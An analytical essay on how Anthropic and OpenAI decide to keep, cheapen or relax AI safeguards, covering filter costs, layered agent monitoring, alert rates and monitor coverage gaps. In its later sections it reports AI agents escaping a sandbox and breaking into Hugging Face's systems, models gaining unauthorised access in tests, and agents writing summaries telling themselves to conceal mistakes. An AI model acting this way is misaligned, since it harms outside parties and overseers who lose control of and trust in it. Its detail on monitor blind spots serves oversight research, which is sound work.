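In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. It thinks the best remedy would be for outside bodies, possibly national regulators, to oversee every leading developer. Until then, Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations if others do not.

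Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It therefore gave up the pledge partly because it expected a burdensome pause to become more likely, which is almost the opposite of dropping a safeguard because it is rarely triggered.

Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections when it dropped the pledge, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. The writers' first reaction to the new policy was nonetheless rather negative.

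Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has a model that could replace all its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so it lapses when a rival catches up, which is when the pressure to save time on safety is probably greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't commit to pausing.

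Whether the old pledge was worth keeping depends mainly on how competitors would respond to a pause. If they slowed down too, or if governments stepped in, the pledge protected people well beyond Anthropic's own customers. If competitors carried on, a pause would remove the risk from Anthropic's next model but not from theirs. Nobody has tested this, because Anthropic never had to pause alone under the pledge.

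### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI has kept a similar option for individual safeguards. It writes in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall danger, and keep its own safeguards more protective (presumably than the rival's).

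A reasonable argument for the clause is that a filter prevents less harm if the people it blocks can get the same answer elsewhere. If nine in ten of the people blocked by the hypothetical company's filter would get the recipe from a rival's chatbot, the filter prevents only a tenth of the harm it seems to prevent. Assuming one demand a year and no cost for wrong blocks, each harm would then have to cause a loss of $25 million, rather than $2.5 million, to justify the filter.

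This reasoning is a problem because every company can use it. Suppose two chatbots each have a filter that stops 80% of dangerous requests, the filters fail independently, and a determined attacker tries both. Together, the filters stop the attacker 64% of the time. If one company drops its filter, the attacker always succeeds, and the other company can truthfully say that its own filter no longer stops this person.

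OpenAI's four conditions should slow this kind of decline. A company that always stays more protective than its rival cannot lower its safeguards to the rival's level, and the public announcement would let others object. But OpenAI itself would judge whether the conditions were met. Fortune (2025) reports that critics of the new framework singled out the clause.

The clause may also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. Three months earlier, when OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties, it had called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

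### Relaxation on evidence of low risk

Neither company's text has a clause about rarely triggered safeguards, but both have more general wording that could justify removing one if there is good evidence of low risk.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months that describes its protections. The company may later depart from that description if it tracks and reports noteworthy changes, and it says it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes "do not significantly increase the level of risk". Removing a filter that duplicates other protections could meet this standard. The standard doesn't apply to temporary changes, although someone could get a weapons recipe during a few days without a filter.

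Anthropic sets a stricter standard for chemical and biological weapons. It plans to maintain filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", the 2025 system that screens Claude's conversations. It may change the details as long as the protection is no weaker. To drop such a filter, Anthropic would have to show that the remaining protections withstand attack as well as the filter did, which it couldn't do with a log that merely has no confirmed activations.

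OpenAI's wording is looser. Before release, a model with "High" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier, needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A "Critical" model, which could open new routes to severe harm, also needs them during development. An internal group reviews the safeguards and OpenAI's leaders decide. OpenAI also commits to "reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges", which could lead it to add a safeguard or drop one.

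Unlike the US nuclear regulator's guide, neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's announcement includes a numerical limit on added risk, so an outsider can't work out beforehand whether either company's rules would permit removing a particular safeguard.

OpenAI says that a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to reverse for the company to track it. Frequency is not one of the criteria, so a danger that has never caused an incident can still qualify.

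### Reasons companies have given

The table lists six changes and the companies' explanations for them. Some of the changes affect tests or promises instead of safeguards that act on a model.

| Change | Date | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards | October 2024 | Models at the level first chosen would not need them |
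| Anthropic extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six | October 2024 | The shorter interval left too little time for thorough tests |
| Anthropic stopped promising to protect its less capable models from distillation, in which outsiders train a copy on a model's answers | October 2024 | Those models could not yet do serious harm |
| OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework | April 2025 | It would handle persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse |
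| Anthropic excluded more kinds of insider from the threats its security must withstand | May 2025 | Few employees could steal a model, and theft was not the likeliest route to harm |
| Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause | February 2026 | A pause by one company could leave the least careful ones in the lead |

Anthropic's May 2025 change to its security standard for more capable models comes closest to relaxing a safeguard on the grounds that it would rarely be needed. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state. The change extended this exception to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat it was concerned with required many people to have access to an unguarded model. It said they were more likely to get that access through a universal jailbreak, a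 method that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, than through theft.

This argument is based on how harm would come about, which makes it better than one based on how few theft attempts were logged. Its weakness is that a thief could publish the stolen model, so a single theft could give many people a copy with no filter. Having few capable insiders makes theft less likely, but it doesn't reduce the harm a theft would cause.

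Fortune describes OpenAI's change to how it handles persuasion risks as a move from mandatory testing to voluntary consideration. OpenAI was relying on investigations of misuse and rules on political campaigning to cover the same danger. These mostly work after release, so they can't fully replace a test that might have delayed the release.

### Making a safeguard cheaper

Anthropic's weapons filter is the best-documented case of a company reducing a safeguard's burden instead of removing it. The table compares the original Constitutional Classifiers with their successor.

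| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Added computation | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Effect on ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more refusals | 0.05% of queries flagged |
| Attack tests | Successful attacks fell from 86% to 4.4% on synthetic prompts | Strong protection reported after more than 1,700 hours of attacks by testers |

The fall from 86% to 4.4% is especially useful because the model's refusal training was active in both cases. If the attacks that still worked were among those that had worked before, the filter stopped about 95% of the attacks that got past refusal training. A company needs to know this share before it removes a filter. But developers generated the attack prompts with a language model, and human attackers may be more inventive. In a public challenge Anthropic held in February 2025, participants found a universal jailbreak against a version of the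 system.

The lower cost also weakens the case for removal. If other costs stay the same, the 2026 version can be worth its cost while preventing about a twenty-fourth as much harm as the earlier version needed to.

Anthropic had considered the newer filter's two-stage design by October 2024, when it planned to have a small model scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one (Anthropic, 2026).

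OpenAI uses a similar arrangement to watch its own AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running code and using other tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes its layers:

1. Probes, which are small classifiers, look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI accepts false alarms at this point so that the probes catch as much as possible.
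2. A language model reads the agent's recent messages, reasoning and use of tools.
3. An investigating agent examines the cases that the reviewer flags. It can read the full history and run code to check the evidence.
4. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation takes place before anyone gets an alert. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), it compares the agent's record with network logs.

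OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes pass, which lets the company estimate how much the probes miss. If the reviewer read 50,000 of a million passed records and found nothing, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 60 misses in the million, provided the reviewer recognised every real problem. The random sample is much less useful for stopping a particular incident.

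OpenAI skips the cheap check for its most sensitive work, sending every record from its frontier training runs and from internal use of its coding agent Codex straight to the reviewer. The company therefore saves money mainly where it expects less danger, which is better than reducing every check by the same amount.

### How often monitors of AI agents raise alarms

In March 2026, OpenAI published an early count of the alerts raised by its monitoring of internal coding agents. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (2026) reports that a model had reviewed tens of millions of the agents' records over five months for misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended. No conversation led to an alert at the highest severity, and about 1,000 led to moderate alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing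 the monitor.

If "tens of millions" means 30 million, there was at most one moderate alert per 30,000 records. There were no highest-level alerts in five months, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about seven a year. Someone who wanted to save computation could have used these figures to argue that the monitor was hardly needed.

Four months later, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident began in internal cybersecurity evaluations where, Diario TI reports, OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not active. Even if the March count of zero was accurate, it covered coding agents at work, so it was not evidence about evaluations that invited agents to break into things.

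Monitoring was incomplete even for coding agents. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, tested OpenAI's earlier system and found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has since corrected most of the faults they found.

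Anthropic had a similar gap. Its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, in a part of its traffic where the company reviewed only a 0.2% sample. At that rate, even an incident spread over 100 independently sampled records would escape review about 82% of the time. Anthropic says monitors cover most of its high-risk internal use, but it publishes no percentages.

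Alarm rates can also change greatly from one model to the next. Agents on long tasks write summaries of their work to continue from, and some included instructions to conceal mistakes. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors flagged such behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries they checked during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.27% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. The newer model may behave better, but the rate would also fall if it hid its intentions better or if the monitor became less sensitive.

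Incident counts are hard to compare because they depend on what a company looks for. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models got past monitors or guardrails. Most occurred in tests the companies had set up to study such behaviour, and nobody is known to have suffered tangible harm. The figure doesn't show a rise from OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts, because it covers two companies, a wider range of tests and possibly a different definition of an incident. A useful published count would separate planned tests from ordinary work and include the severity of each alert and the share of traffic reviewed by people or automated systems.

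Besides stopping agents, monitors inform decisions about training. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that staff follow the flags throughout training and use them when deciding whether to continue or modify it. If OpenAI removed a monitor because it now rarely raised flags, the company would lose the means of finding out whether the next model was worse.

### What the companies added after the incidents

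OpenAI responded to the summer's incidents by adding safeguards. Its monitoring now covers every frontier training run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, as well as all internal Codex use. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company describes protections for each stage, from sandboxed research to public release. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* lists several of the changes:

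- Frontier models no longer have live internet access during training.
- Separate permissions, virtual machines and network boundaries contain the agents, so that OpenAI doesn't rely on a single sandbox.
- A central control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.
- Staff must prepare a safety case, with stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. OpenAI accepts that this will slow its releases.

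To check the new monitors, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. In the real incident, the agents breached Hugging Face more than 30 hours after that point. The alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI also designed the new system knowing what had happened, so the replay was an easier test than an unfamiliar attack would be. No outside organisation has published a check of the replay.

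An incident in September is better evidence because OpenAI did not stage it. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. However, one detection in one incident shows only, at 95% confidence, that the monitors catch more than 5% of such events.

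OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists other ways the company tests the monitors, including simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and attempts by staff to defeat them. These serve the same purpose as proof tests in a process plant.

OpenAI's monitoring still has gaps. Outside frontier training, staff receive alerts only during working hours, so they may not see a problem detected within 30 minutes on a weekend until Monday. The company has also turned off alerts to people for internal Codex traffic.

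There is less public information about what Anthropic added. Its August risk report describes its monitoring as of 15 July, so it doesn't cover later changes. Anthropic uses automated monitors to review records after the event, and these monitors are weaker models than the ones they check. METR reviewed the report in October and agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to the safeguards. If METR is right, a lack of alerts at Anthropic shows only that current models place few demands on the monitors.

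### Complaints that safeguards block legitimate work

The companies were adding safeguards while some customers wanted fewer. Security staff have one of the strongest complaints, because their work looks much like an attack. An employee checking whether a known flaw affects a hospital's server may need the same code as a criminal trying to break in. If a filter blocks the request, the employee loses time, while a skilled criminal may already have other tools.

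A better filter can solve only part of this problem. If an employee and an intruder send exactly the same words, a classifier that reads only those words will allow both or block both, whatever its threshold. To tell them apart, the company needs information about the user, such as proof of employment and permission from the server's owner.

Anthropic responds by varying the safeguards by user. Under its current policy, trusted users can get exemptions from the filters. In October 2024, it published a plan to assess a partner's trustworthiness and the benefit of the work, and to let this vetting replace part of the standard protection. That year it also decided to require access controls and monitoring for trusted users, instead of the intensive attack tests that a generally available system must pass.

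The hypothetical company could do the same for the 2,000 specialists who receive nearly all of its 5,000 wrong blocks a day. Exempting them would end most of the complaints and leave the filter on for everyone else. But the managers had set a limit of 0.01 additional harmful answers a year. If refusal training would not stop an exempt user, each account could have at most a 1 in 200,000 chance per year of being used to get a harmful answer, whether by a dishonest owner or by someone with a stolen password. Vetting alone is unlikely to achieve that, so the company would also have to monitor the exempt accounts and keep the filter on for requests that no specialist needs to make.

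OpenAI says that investing early in tests and safeguards will let it make the benefits of potentially harmful abilities available. The conflict between those benefits and the possible harm has grown sharper as its models have improved in these areas. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designates Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. Both security teams and intruders would value this ability highly.

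Large customers can ask for fewer refusals overall, as well as exemptions from single filters. Mother Jones cites a report by the Intercept that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a custom tool with "minimal refusal rates". This is a request to weaken a safeguard because it activates too often, so a low number of activations would not be a reason to grant it. OpenAI would need to know which refusals blocked authorised work and which prevented harm, and a target for the overall refusal rate does not distinguish between them.
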